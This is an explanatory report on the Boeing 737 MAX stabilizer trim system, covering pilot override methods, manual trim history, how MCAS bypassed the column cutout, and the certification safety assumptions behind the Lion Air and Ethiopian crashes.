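# Override pathways and manual trim authority on the Boeing 737 MAX

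## How a 737 pilot controls and stops the stabilizer

The 737 MAX is the latest generation of the Boeing 737, a twin-engine airliner that first flew in 1967. Two MAX airplanes crashed shortly after takeoff. Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta on October 29, 2018, and all 189 people on board died. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 left Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, and all 157 on board died. On both flights, an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small rear wing that sets the airplane's pitch balance. A 737 pilot has six ways to resist, stop or reverse such a movement. This report examines which of the six still worked on the MAX, when, and for which pilot.

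### The stabilizer, the elevator and trim

A 737 pilot controls pitch, the up-and-down attitude of the nose, with two sets of surfaces on the tail. The elevators are hinged to the trailing edge of the stabilizer and follow the control column, so pulling the column raises the nose. The whole stabilizer can also change its angle. According to the EAIB's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022), the final report of Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau on Flight 302, a jackscrew (a long threaded rod) runs through a nut on the stabilizer's front spar, and turning the screw raises or lowers the leading edge. Raising the leading edge lowers the airplane's nose. A single electric motor drives the screw, and cables also link the screw to a hand-cranked trim wheel beside each pilot.

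A pilot uses the elevators to maneuver the airplane and the stabilizer to balance it. As speed and flap setting change, the pilot has to hold a steady push or pull on the column, which soon becomes tiring. Moving the stabilizer to the correct angle removes that force, and the airplane is then "in trim". Mistrim is the difference between the stabilizer's actual position and the correct one for the current speed and configuration. Because the correct position depends on speed, mistrim can grow even when the stabilizer isn't moving.

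An indicator beside each trim wheel shows the stabilizer's position on a scale from 0 to about 17 units, with one unit equal to one degree. Zero means full nose-down trim, and higher numbers mean more nose-up. The EAIB puts the total travel at 17.1 degrees, with the leading edge moving between 4.7 degrees up and 12.4 degrees down. The aviation blog Satcom Guru, in an engineer's unofficial commentary on the earlier 737s, gives the same total but puts the limits at 4.2 degrees up and 12.9 degrees down.

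The range over which a pilot can move the stabilizer depends on the control used. Boeing's *737 Flight Crew Operations Manual* (2007) lists the limits for the 737-800, a model from the generation before the MAX. With the flaps retracted, the pilot's electric trim stops at 3.95 units in the nose-down direction, while automatic trim can continue to 0.05, almost four units further. The hand wheel covers everything from -0.20 to 16.9 units.

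A badly positioned stabilizer can overpower the elevator because it is a much larger surface. Moving the stabilizer changes the angle at which the whole tail meets the air, while moving the elevator changes the shape of the tail's rear edge. Elevator travel is also limited, so a pilot who must use most of it to hold the nose level has little left for climbing, and none once the column is fully back.

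A pilot can run out of strength before the control column reaches the end of its travel. Hydraulic actuators move the elevators, so the pilot does not feel the air loads on them. A feel computer instead supplies an artificial force that depends on airspeed and stabilizer position. Another device, the elevator feel shift, makes the column heavier when the airplane seems to be nearing a stall, the loss of lift that occurs when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. The EAIB estimates that it roughly doubles the column force in a typical stall entry. The device uses the same sensors as the stall warning, so a false reading can make the column heavier when a pilot most needs to pull it.

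### What MCAS is for

The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 Next Generation (NG), and they sit higher and farther forward. *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), from the US regulator that certified the airplane, explains that in a few flight conditions, such as the approach to a stall or a tight turn, these engines make the column feel lighter than the regulations allow. MCAS compensates. When the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) passes a threshold, with flaps up and autopilot off, a flight control computer trims the stabilizer nose-down, so the pilot has to pull harder to keep raising the nose. At low speed, one command can move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees, which takes about nine seconds at MCAS's rate of 0.27 degrees per second. Airliners rarely enter these conditions in normal service, but in both accidents a falsely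 high reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor activated MCAS. As first certified, MCAS would issue another nose-down command five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming against it if the reading was still high. The FAA concluded that repeated commands produced a mistrim that the crews could not counter with the elevator alone.

### Six ways to intervene

The table lists the six ways in the order a pilot might try them, starting with the one that needs no thought.

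| Way to intervene | Acts on | Power | Speed | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull or push the column | Elevators | Hydraulic; muscle if hydraulics fail | Immediate | Leaves the mistrim in place |
| Column cutout | Signals to the trim motor | Electrical switches, tripped by the column | Immediate | Cannot reverse trim; does not stop nose-down MCAS |
| Thumb switches | Trim motor | Electric | About 0.2 degrees per second flaps up; more than 0.27 flaps down | MCAS could resume five seconds after release |
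| Stabilizer trim cutout switches | Power to the trim motor | Manual switches | Immediate | Cannot reverse trim; on the MAX, thumb switches stop working too |
| Crank the trim wheel | Jackscrew, through cables | The pilot's arms | About 15 turns per degree | Slow; heavier at high airspeed |
| Grip the trim wheel | Jackscrew, through cables | The pilot's hand | Immediate | Cannot reverse trim |

Pilots naturally respond to a dropping nose by pulling the column, which moves the elevators. Two hydraulic systems power the elevators, and either one is enough. If both fail, the pilot can still move the elevators through the cables, but this takes much more force. Pulling the column has no direct effect on the stabilizer. It holds the nose up only while the pilot keeps pulling, and each further degree of nose-down trim requires a stronger pull.

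When a pilot moves the column against the direction of trim, switches linked to the column interrupt the electrical signals to the trim motor. This column cutout stops most kinds of unwanted trim, and the pilot does not have to diagnose the problem or know that the switches exist. Satcom Guru gives the example of a pilot who trims nose-down while holding the column back. The pull grows heavier as the trim continues, until the cutout stops the motor. The cutout does not correct mistrim that has already built up. On the MAX, Boeing exempted nose-down MCAS trim from the cutout because MCAS has to trim nose-down while the pilot is pulling. Even after the accidents, according to the March 2021 edition of the *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual*, pulling the column back does not interrupt nose-down MCAS trim, though pushing it forward does interrupt nose-up MCAS trim. A separate override switch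 lets the pilots use their own electric trim whatever the column's position, in case the cutout fails and blocks it.

Pilots usually trim with the thumb switches, a pair mounted side by side on the outer edge of each control wheel. One switch arms the motor and the other sets its direction, and the motor runs only if the pilot moves both the same way. The 707, an earlier Boeing jet, had a single switch. Satcom Guru traces the change to the 1961 crash of a Sabena 707 near Brussels, after which it became clear that one jammed switch could run the stabilizer toward its stop. With the two-switch design, both switches would have to jam for that to happen.

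The pilot's thumb switches and automatic trim drive the same motor at different rates, and the motor runs faster with flaps extended than with flaps retracted. The EAIB reports that the switches drive it faster than automatic trim does at either flap setting, and that automatic trim is three times as fast with flaps down as with flaps up. Since the flaps-down rate for automatic trim is 0.27 degrees per second, the ordinary flaps-up rate must be about 0.09. MCAS operated only with flaps up but used the flaps-down rate.

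Flight recorder data from Lion Air 610 suggest that the pilot's thumb switches moved the stabilizer more slowly than MCAS did. With flaps up, a nose-up input of about three seconds on the switches took the stabilizer from 4.8 to 5.4 units, or 0.2 degrees per second. The nose-down MCAS command that followed lasted about eight seconds and took it from 5.4 to 3.4 units, or 0.25 degrees per second. These durations are rounded to the second, and a later four-second input recovered only half a unit, so 0.2 probably overstates the pilot's rate. Even at that rate, a pilot needed twelve or thirteen seconds on the switches to reverse the movement MCAS could make in nine.

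Any input from the thumb switches nevertheless overrode MCAS at once and moved the stabilizer in the direction the pilot chose. According to the EAIB, Boeing assumed in its design that crews would trim all the way back to neutral. Each new MCAS command would then start from a balanced airplane, but if the pilot pressed the switches only briefly, part of the mistrim remained and the next command added to it. If an airplane is in trim at 5 units, for example, two full commands of 2.5 degrees with no correction between them would bring the stabilizer to the nose-down end of the scale.

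Two stabilizer trim cutout switches are side by side on the console between the pilots. On the MAX, moving either one to CUTOUT removes power from the trim motor, so neither MCAS nor the thumb switches can move the stabilizer. On the 737-800, according to Boeing, one switch controlled the pilots' electric trim and the other controlled the autopilot's. Cutting the power reliably stops unwanted electric trim, but two brakes then hold the stabilizer where it is, and the pilots can't use the motor to correct it if it is badly out of position.

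The flight recorder has no channel for the position of the cutout switches, so the EAIB inferred it from other recorded data. The recorder registers a thumb-switch command only when both cutout switches are in the normal position, but it always registers the flight control computer's commands. If the computer commands trim and the stabilizer does not move, at least one switch must be at CUTOUT. MCAS has no channel either, so investigators identified it from the combination of autopilot off, flaps up, a nose-down command from the computer, and stabilizer movement at 0.27 degrees per second. Any account of who did what, and when, on the accident flights therefore rests partly on inference.

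With the motor off, pilots can move the stabilizer only with the trim wheels. Each wheel has a fold-out handle, and cables carry the pilot's effort to the jackscrew. The EAIB gives about 15 turns per degree. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* reports a similar figure. Investigators calculated that the Ethiopian crew needed 40 turns to correct 2.5 degrees of mistrim, or 16 turns per degree. At one turn per second, a brisk pace, removing a single full MCAS command would take 40 seconds, assuming the pilot could turn the wheel. The *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual* warns that the effort may be higher in some conditions, "such as at high airspeeds", because air loads on a mistrimmed tail resist the jackscrew. The 737-800 manual has the same warning but doesn't mention airspeed.

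Finally, a pilot can grasp the trim wheel, which spins whenever the motor runs. According to both manuals, this will stop the stabilizer. It requires no electrical power or working switch, and it works against any source of trim, including MCAS. In the weeks after the Lion Air crash, Satcom Guru wrote that this gives crews "ultimate authority over stabilizer trim", which is fair in a mechanical sense. In practice, a pilot must first notice that the wheel is turning when it should not, and a moving trim wheel is a normal sight on a 737. The Speed Trim System, an older automatic function that adjusts the stabilizer to steady the airplane's speed, also turns the wheel, most often during takeoff, climb and go-around. Gripping the wheel also takes a hand away from the column, possibly while the pilot is pulling hard, and it does not recover the trim already lost. If the motor still has power when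 the pilot lets go, the stabilizer can start moving again.

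## Manual trim on earlier 737s, 1967 to 2011

Once a 737 crew cuts power to the trim motor, only the hand-cranked wheels can move the stabilizer. Boeing knew before the first 737 flew that a badly mistrimmed stabilizer could make such wheels very hard to turn. In the early 1980s it taught 737-200 crews how to work around the problem, but it then left the instructions out of the manuals for later models.

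### Why the wheel becomes hard to turn

The effort needed to turn the handle depends partly on airspeed. Moving air exerts a dynamic pressure equal to half its density multiplied by the square of its speed. The force on a tail surface is this pressure multiplied by the surface's area and by a coefficient that depends mainly on its angle to the air. If the angle stays the same, doubling the airspeed quadruples the force.

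In *Trim Cutout with Severe Out-of-Trim Stabilizer can be difficult to recover* (Satcom Guru, 2019), former Boeing engineer Peter Lemme traced that force to the jackscrew. The stabilizer turns on a pivot about a third of the way back from its leading edge. The jackscrew holds the front, and the elevator is well behind the pivot. When the pilot pulls the column, the elevator's trailing edge rises and the air pushes the back of the tail down, which pushes the front up and loads the jackscrew. To trim nose-up, the pilot has to crank the front down against this load.

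Pulling the column to hold the nose level therefore makes the trim wheel harder to turn. Hydraulic actuators hold the elevator in place, but the pilots have to turn the trim wheel with only their own strength.

The stabilizer also produces a load, and Lemme revised his account of it several times in the days after he published. In the final version, a stabilizer at the nose-down limit of the pilots' electric trim, with flaps up, produces almost no lift. If automatic trim drives it further, the stabilizer produces an upward force behind its pivot, which pushes its front down and helps a pilot cranking nose-up. Lemme judged that the elevator's load outweighs this help. The Air Current (2019), an aviation news publication, corrected its article in the same way. It had first reported that the stabilizer and elevator loads combined against the crew, and then attributed the problem to the elevator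 alone. Both accounts are qualitative, so they are better evidence for the direction of the load than for its size.

Balancing the turning effects about the pivot gives the load on the jackscrew:

F = (b × E − c × S) / a

Here E is the downward force on the elevator and S is the upward force on the stabilizer. The distances from the pivot to the jackscrew, the elevator force and the stabilizer force are a, b and c. The torque needed to turn the screw against this load is:

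T = F × p / (2π × η)

The stabilizer's front edge moves a distance p along the screw with each turn, and η is the share of the pilot's work that friction does not absorb. Friction grows with the load, because the load presses the nut harder against the screw. If the wheel makes n turns for each turn of the screw, and the handle is a distance r from the axle, the force at the handle is:

H = T / (n × r)

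Gearing that requires many turns makes the wheel easier to turn but slows trimming. The formula omits drag from the cables and from a clutch in the trim drive, which the pilot must overcome even when the air load is small.

Suppose a pilot holds the elevator and stabilizer at the same angles at 220 knots and at 340 knots. Dynamic pressure rises by a factor of (340/220)², or about 2.4. If turning the handle took an arbitrary 20 pounds of force at 220 knots, it would take about 48 pounds at 340. At 15 turns per degree, removing 2 degrees of mistrim takes 30 turns at either speed. This comparison leaves out friction and Mach effects, the changes in airflow that appear as an airplane approaches the speed of sound. The tests of 2019 and 2020 measured the forces. In a real recovery, the first turns would be the hardest because each turn reduces the pull the pilot has to hold.

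The 737's electric trim motor may still move the stabilizer when the load is too heavy for a pilot to trim by hand. According to Lemme, Boeing designed the motor to keep running under severe mistrim. Pilots of the first big jets could not always count on their trim motors to do this. Lemme quotes *Handling the Big Jets* (1967), in which the British test pilot D.P. Davies warned that a very high elevator load could stall a stabilizer drive. Davies advised pilots to keep the trim button pressed and slowly ease off the stick.

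### The roller coaster technique

The same remedy works for a hand-cranked wheel. Boeing described it for the 707 in the May 1961 issue of its *Airliner* magazine, in a passage that Satcom Guru reproduces. The pilot relaxes the force on the column, cranks in some trim, after a few seconds corrects the airplane's attitude with the elevators, and repeats.

For the 737, the clearest instructions come from Boeing's training manual for the 737-200, dated February 1982. An Australian pilot who had flown the type gave the original documentation to The Air Current, and Lemme published a longer extract with its page number. For a stabilizer stuck too far nose-up, Boeing first advised pilots to slow down, extend the flaps and reduce thrust. Banking 30 degrees or more would also take some of the force off the column. Boeing kept the "roller coaster" for cases in which other methods failed. With a stabilizer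 stuck too far nose-down, the pilot proceeds as follows:

1. Pull the column until the nose is well above the horizon.
2. Slowly relax the pull, so that the elevator moves back toward neutral and its load on the jackscrew falls.
3. Crank the wheel nose-up while the nose drops.
4. Pull the nose up again, and repeat until the airplane is in trim.

The airplane loses altitude during the technique, and the surviving quotations differ on how far the nose should fall. In Lemme's extract, it drops below the horizon. *The Roller Coaster technique in Boeing 737's* (Centaurus, 2026), a PPRuNe forum post by a pseudonymous Australian pilot, quotes the same passage with the nose dropping only "to" the horizon. Neither version says how much altitude is lost. An airplane flying at 340 knots on a path 5 degrees below level descends about 50 feet each second, so thirty turns at one per second would lose roughly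 1,500 feet. A crew that began by pulling the nose high would gain some altitude first, but severe mistrim leaves little elevator travel for that pull.

In a 1975 document cited by The Air Current, Boeing called the maneuver the "least desirable" way to recover from mistrim. The Australian pilot recalled that his company practiced it in 737-200 simulators. The 1982 instructions are documented, but the account of this training rests on his memory.

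### What the later manuals kept

Boeing did not carry the detailed maneuver over to the training documents for the 737 Classic (the -300, -400 and -500) in the mid-1980s. The Air Current reports that it was also missing from the NG documents in the 1990s and from the MAX documents. Neither The Air Current nor Satcom Guru gives a reason from Boeing. Boeing's low opinion of the technique in 1975 and the discomfort it would cause in the cabin may each have contributed. Centaurus concedes that the sudden changes in g-force would be unpleasant, but considers this trivial compared with a high-speed crash.

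The NG training manual retained a short passage in which Boeing warned that correcting the mistrim might take effort from both pilots. In the worst cases, they might have to "aerodynamically relieve the airloads" before the wheel would turn. The passage has no instruction to release the column and no sequence of steps. CNN (2019) quoted supplemental Boeing wording that manual trimming "may require elevator load alleviation". That wording identifies the surface responsible, but a pilot would still have to work out that relieving the elevator means letting the nose drop.

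The NG manual's next sentence told pilots to accelerate or decelerate toward the in-trim speed, the speed at which the stabilizer's current position would be correct. For a stabilizer stuck too far nose-up, that speed is usually lower, so slowing down reduces both the mistrim and the air load. For one stuck too far nose-down, it is usually higher. Accelerating then reduces the mistrim but increases the dynamic pressure on the tail, and few pilots would choose to accelerate close to the ground with the nose already dropping.

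It is uncertain how many NG pilots understood the passage. Centaurus (2019), in *Boeing advice on "aerodynamically relieving airloads" using manual stabilizer trim*, wrote that few did and that, as far as he knew, simulator training for manual trim did not cover the technique. According to AirInsight's *Implying MAX problems extend to the 737NG is a stretch too far* (2019), many 737 pilots have trained on the roller coaster. Neither source gives a count, and both could be right about different generations of pilots. Pilots seem to have had little practice with the wheel itself. One 737 pilot told Freed (2019), in *Regulators knew before crashes that 737 MAX trim control was confusing*, that he had used manual trim only once in the simulator, and compared turning the wheel to winding a boat winch.

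### From two trim motors to one

Until the NG, the 737 had two electric trim actuators. One served the pilots' thumb switches and the other the autopilot, as Lemme explains in Satcom Guru's *737 Pitch Trim Incidents* (2019). The two cutout switches with separate functions came from this arrangement. On the NG, Boeing replaced the pair of actuators with a single one that takes commands from both sources. Boeing also describes a single motor in its 737-800 manual.

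This difference affected which trim controls a crew still had after a failure. On a 737-300 operated by the British airline Jet2, a circuit breaker tripped and disabled the autopilot's actuator, but the thumb switches still worked after the captain disconnected the autopilot. On the NG, a fault in one control circuit may leave the other working, but a motor failure disables both kinds of electric trim, leaving only the trim wheel.

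Pilots could often trim the aircraft adequately with the manual wheel alone. In 2018 the electric trim on a Sunwing 737-800 stopped responding after takeoff from Vancouver, and the crew flew on to Toronto using manual trim. They could not use the autopilot and had to fly lower, which burned more fuel, so they asked for priority on arrival. In another case, a Speed Trim runaway interfered with the pilots' electric trim, and they used the wheel without further difficulty. Neither report mentions severe mistrim, so these cases don't show how the wheel behaves under the loads Lemme described.

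The wheel could fail even without such loads. On October 10, 2001, the trim motor of an Alaska Airlines 737-700 seized as the airplane climbed away from Santa Ana, California. The thumb switches did nothing, and the crew could not move the wheel. They diverted to Los Angeles and landed safely, but mechanics there could not move the stabilizer either. According to a Boeing representative, the crew would have had to push hard enough to overcome the system's normal friction and make the motor's clutch slip. The pilot, who had trained for a jammed stabilizer in the simulator, told his company that he applied "a lot more force" than the simulator had required without moving the wheel.

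In April 2019 the YouTube channel Mentour Pilot and the news site Leeham News recreated a nose-down runaway in an NG simulator. The Air Current reports that while one pilot held the column back, the other could barely turn the trim wheel and was nearly out of breath. This result agrees with the physics, but a simulator reproduces only the wheel forces programmed into it, and in 2001 those forces were too low for at least one kind of failure.

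Trim failures were uncommon and, before the MAX, seldom serious. Lemme searched a US accident database and found no 737 accident before Lion Air 610 that was caused by a trim malfunction. Brian Lowe, an air safety researcher, objected that crews and airlines usually report such events through non-public channels. He extrapolated from Canadian reports, assuming that the United States has about twelve times as many events as Canada and that the world has twice as many as the United States. This gave 10 to 16 trim occurrences a year, including at least one jam. Using Lowe's data, Satcom Guru estimated that the worldwide 737 fleet loses stabilizer trim about once a month and has at least one runaway a year. The multipliers are rules of thumb, so these figures give only an order of magnitude. Of the runaways Lemme could classify, three came from fused relays and three from the NG's shared actuator.

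### The size of the wheel and the tail

A smaller trim wheel takes more force to turn, because the force needed at the handle varies inversely with the handle's distance from the axle. Moving the handle a tenth closer would raise the force by about 11 percent. Pilots often repeat the claim that Boeing made the wheel smaller between the Classic and the NG. In the PPRuNe thread *MAX's Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures*, one participant wrote that the NG had smaller trim wheels and a larger stabilizer, and that Boeing had not enlarged the elevators in proportion.

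If that is correct, the NG combined a heavier wheel with an elevator less able to hold the nose up against a runaway. The participant introduced these points with "As I understand it" and cited no drawing or parts list, so they are recollection. The change from two motors to one is much better supported because Boeing described the single motor in its manual.

### What regulators asked about the NG

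US rule 25.671 requires that, after any single failure in the flight controls other than a jam, the airplane be capable of continued safe flight and landing "without requiring exceptional piloting skill or strength". The rule applies to trim systems and has a separate provision for jams, but it sets no limit in pounds on the strength a pilot may need. Boeing quoted the rule in its safety analysis of the MAX's trim system, which the FAA (2022) released with most of the findings redacted. Some of the hazard ratings in that analysis came unchanged from the NG, but the redactions hide which ones.

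The European certification record for the NG has little on trim. EASA (2025), the European Union's aviation regulator, lists the special conditions, exemptions and equivalent-safety findings that apply to the 737-700 and 737-800, which European authorities approved in 1998. An equivalent-safety finding accepts a design that does not literally comply with a rule because other features compensate. None of the listed items has trim in its title. Regulators may have raised questions in meetings or flight tests that do not appear in the titles, but the list suggests that manual trim was not a formal obstacle to approval. Individual national authorities, rather than a joint European body, validated the design of the 737-100 through -500.

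European regulators also allowed Boeing to meet the original version of a general systems-safety rule, 25.1309, for NG systems that were neither new nor significantly changed. The concession appears in a European note attached to the UK CAA's *Type-Certificate Data Sheet UK.TC.A.00004 for Boeing 737* (2022). The version that applied to the trim system would have depended on whether replacing two trim motors with one counted as a significant change. The same note includes a finding, for the MAX only, on when pilots might need the trim wheel because the thumb switches could not fully trim the airplane. The finding does not address whether a pilot can turn the wheel under a heavy load.

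Regulators took up that question for the NG in 2019, after both accidents. In May, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the FAA had widened its review of the MAX to include emergency procedures on older 737s. According to AVweb's *MAX Training Issues Expand To NGs*, the FAA was examining whether procedures that relied on a quick reaction to an unexpected nose-down movement gave pilots enough time. AirInsight described a narrower concern. Through work in an NG simulator, regulators had learned of a problem that might prevent recovery from a runaway at low altitude. The roller coaster is of little help at that height because the airplane needs room to descend.

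Business Insider reported Boeing's reply that "the safety of the 737 NG is not in question", which cited more than 20 years of service and 200 million flight hours. That record is strong evidence that the NG as a whole protected its passengers from runaway trim, but weaker evidence about the manual trim wheel. The column cutout normally stopped a nose-down runaway before a large mistrim could build up, so NG crews would seldom have had to crank the wheel against a severely mistrimmed tail while holding the column back.

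## How MCAS was allowed to trim against the pilot's pull, 2012 to 2017

Boeing had to change the column cutout on the MAX. A pilot who is slowing toward a stall or tightening a turn is already pulling the column, and the original cutout would have switched MCAS off in response.

In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities called MCAS a new use of the stabilizer because it was meant to change the feel of the column, not to trim the airplane. Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS new, partly because a version already flew on a military tanker based on the 767. Speed Trim had also used the stabilizer to adjust column forces, but a pilot could stop its nose-down trim by pulling. The reviewers thought FAA specialists who knew the details would probably have required an issue paper,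 a document in which the manufacturer and the regulator settle how a design will meet the rules. Work on that paper would likely have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator.

### The bypass

Each control column has its own switching module. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on Lion Air 610, Boeing modified the first officer's module so that the aft cutout switch had no effect while MCAS was active. Peter Lemme traced the circuit for Satcom Guru from wiring diagrams he found online, and warned that he might have made mistakes. In his reconstruction, the signal travels as follows:

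1. The flight control computer sends a nose-down command toward the trim motor. Normally, this command passes through contacts that open when the pilot pulls the column far enough back.
2. When MCAS activates, the computer also switches on a second output, labeled MCAS ENGAGE, which the NG did not have.
3. This output operates a relay in the column switching module, and the relay gives the nose-down command a path around the open contacts.
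4. The same relay selects the motor's faster, flaps-down rate.
5. The command passes through a travel-limit switch and reaches the motor.

One output therefore removed the column cutout's protection and tripled the trim speed. When MCAS stopped commanding, the bypass ended and the aft cutout worked normally again, so it could still stop a nose-down command from Speed Trim, for example. Lemme also found that on the NG, pulling the column interrupted both the computer's nose-down command and a separate signal that armed the motor. On the MAX, the pull no longer interrupted the arming signal, so pilots had less protection than on the NG even when MCAS was idle.

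Nothing else in the circuit would have caught a false command. Each flight control computer contains two processors, one to issue commands and one to check them. For Speed Trim, the checking processor could turn on a warning light but could not stop the trim. Lemme found no such warning for MCAS and could not tell whether the checking processor checked MCAS. He noted that Speed Trim on the Boeing 757 and 747-400 had two sets of inputs and two processors, and also kept its column cutout.

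Only one of the MAX's two computers ran MCAS on any given flight, and it used the angle-of-attack sensor on its own side. KNKT explains that the left computer ran MCAS on the first flight after the airplane was powered up, and that the two computers then alternated from flight to flight. A faulty sensor could therefore trigger MCAS on one flight but not on the next.

### One command after another

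MCAS varied the size of each command with the angle of attack and the Mach number, the airplane's speed relative to the speed of sound. In a real high-angle maneuver, it was supposed to move the stabilizer back to where it had started once the angle of attack had fallen far enough. A sensor stuck at a high reading never showed that fall, so MCAS never reversed the trim it had applied.

The FAA found that releasing the thumb switches started the five-second reset, however brief the input, and that each new command moved the stabilizer by an increment that did not depend on its current position. By this logic, a pilot who only held the column would have faced a single command of up to 2.5 degrees, but tapping the thumb switches would have led to another command five seconds later.

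The effect of MCAS depended on how long the pilot trimmed against it, as a worked example shows. The example assumes that the airplane is in trim at 7 units, its speed stays constant, and a stuck sensor produces a full command in every cycle. A full command lasts about 9.3 seconds. Undoing it with the thumb switches takes 12.5 seconds at 0.2 degrees per second, a rate the Joint Authorities Technical Review also gives. Each cycle in the table ends with the five-second wait.

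| Pilot's response to each command | Thumb trim per cycle | Position after one cycle | After two | After three | Time for three cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for it to finish, then trims back fully | 12.5 seconds | 7.0 units | 7.0 units | 7.0 units | 80 seconds |
| Waits for it to finish, then trims for 3 seconds | 3 seconds | 5.1 units | 3.2 units | 1.3 units | 52 seconds |
| Interrupts it after 4 seconds, then trims back fully | 5.4 seconds | 7.0 units | 7.0 units | 7.0 units | 43 seconds |

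The pilot in the first row keeps control but must hold the switches nearly half the time for as long as MCAS remains powered. The pilot in the second row loses 1.9 degrees per cycle. In less than a minute, the airplane is 5.7 degrees out of trim, and a fourth command would drive the stabilizer to its nose-down limit. In a simulator session after the Lion Air crash, one participant called the column "too heavy" after two full uncorrected commands had put the airplane 5 degrees out of trim, according to passages of the Indonesian report that Satcom Guru quotes.

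Boeing's safety case assumed a response like the one in the third row, in which the pilot trims against MCAS early and keeps trimming until the column force is gone.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

MCAS began as a weaker function with a narrower purpose. Boeing applied to certify the MAX in June 2012 and, late that year, had pilots test MCAS failures in its engineering flight simulator. At that stage, MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees and worked only at high speed. According to the Indonesian report, as quoted by Satcom Guru, the pilots flew one test in which the false trim began during a wind-up turn (a steadily tightening turn) and another in which it began in level flight.

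Flight tests then showed that the airplane's behavior near the stall was also unacceptable at low speed with the flaps up and Speed Trim alone. In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to cover this case and raised its limit at low Mach numbers to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original. The limit decreased at higher Mach numbers to 0.65 degrees, close to the original value.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C of the software requirements, which contained only high-speed values. Boeing added the low-speed values in Revision D, and the FAA certified the airplane in March 2017 with Revision E. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that adding low speeds did not require a new analysis. Indonesian investigators, quoted in Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final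 report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), found that the higher limit let MCAS move the stabilizer much further than the original safety assessment had specified.

The FAA was poorly placed to notice problems with MCAS. Boeing had spread its description of the system over several documents, many of them revised 737 NG documents, and had not updated some of its certification plans to include the low-speed function. The FAA initially kept responsibility for reviewing the MCAS safety documents, then delegated it to Boeing staff authorized to act on its behalf. The Boeing organization they belonged to had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office overseeing it had 45. The reviewers believed that direct FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

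### Why Boeing rated the failure "major"

Certification engineers rate a failure by its worst effect, as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The more severe the rating, the less likely the failure must be, and so the more protection the design needs. Boeing rated a false MCAS command in normal flight as "major", even if it used the system's full authority. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains that a failure with this rating could reduce control capability, reduce redundancy or increase the crew's workload. The Indonesian investigators, quoted by AirInsight, concluded that the "major" rating meant Boeing did not have to do a more rigorous analysis.

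In 2019, Boeing gave investigators three reasons for the rating. Pilots would readily notice unintended trim because the wheel would turn, the flight path would change or the column would grow heavier. They could return the airplane to level flight with either the column or the trim. If the nose-down movement continued, they would recognize a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure for it.

It is unclear whether Boeing's pilots flew the 2.5-degree case in the simulator before certification. One passage of the Indonesian report, quoted by Satcom Guru, indicates that they flew a false command to the full low-speed limit and rated it "minor". In a later passage, the investigators concluded that the simulations had covered only the 0.6-degree high-speed case. The NTSB notes that pilots re-evaluated the hazards in the simulator after the 2016 change but does not specify which movement they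 flew. According to all three accounts, Boeing left the overall rating unchanged. The Indonesian investigators reported that Boeing reasoned that the high-speed failures had received the more severe ratings and were still valid.

Outside the normal flight envelope, in maneuvers such as the wind-up turn, Boeing rated the same failure "hazardous". That rating limits a failure to one in ten million flight hours. Boeing met the limit by counting the chance that the airplane would be in such a maneuver at all, which it put at one in a thousand:

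10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

The first term is the MCAS failure rate per hour, and the second is the chance of being outside the normal envelope. Lemme pointed out that this calculation allowed ten times as many MCAS failures in the "hazardous" case as in the "major" one, for which the limit was 10⁻⁵. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also objected to the factor of one in a thousand, which Boeing had taken from guidance on choosing flight-test conditions. The reviewers did not consider using it a standard way to prove that a system is reliable enough.

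The discount helps explain why a single sensor was acceptable. Lemme put the declared failure rate of one angle-of-attack vane at 10⁻⁵ per hour. That rate just meets the limit for a "major" failure but is 100 times the limit for a "hazardous" one. In Lemme's view, an undiscounted "hazardous" rating would have required two sensors and two separate hardware paths. He argued that Boeing should have applied that rating as soon as it bypassed the column cutout.

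In its analysis of combined failures across the whole airplane, Boeing examined only the worst combination of sensor faults, in which one angle-of-attack signal was lost and the other was wrong. It had classed that combination as catastrophic before adding MCAS, so it did not revise the analysis. It never worked through the effects of a single false angle-of-attack reading with MCAS installed, and that fault occurred on both accident flights.

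### The three-second assumption

A false command is easier to control if the pilot stops it early. FAA guidance for test flights commonly allows one second for a pilot to recognize a malfunction and three more to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers had come to design aircraft on the assumption that airline pilots would react as quickly. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabilizer 1.08 degrees in those four seconds, which Boeing assumed a pilot could control. At the ordinary flaps-up rate for automatic trim, the stabilizer would have moved about 0.36 degrees in the same time.

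Boeing used a still smaller figure to show that the airplane was controllable when out of trim. Rule 25.255 requires the demonstration to use the mistrim produced by three seconds of trimming at the normal rate, unless the rule's alternative is greater. The pilot must be able to pull 1.5 g from an overspeed dive with no more than 125 pounds of force. Boeing used the thumb switches' rate of 0.2 degrees per second, which gives 0.6 degrees. Three seconds at the MCAS rate would have given 0.81 degrees, and a full MCAS command would have given more than four times the tested mistrim.

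The reviewers found no studies that supported the FAA's timing guidance. They traced the three-second figure to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A test pilot also knows which failure is coming and how to respond. The reviewers cited FAA studies in which private pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to respond to malfunctions. They also cited a NASA study in which practicing airline pilots responded more slowly than the guidance assumes, even when they expected the event.

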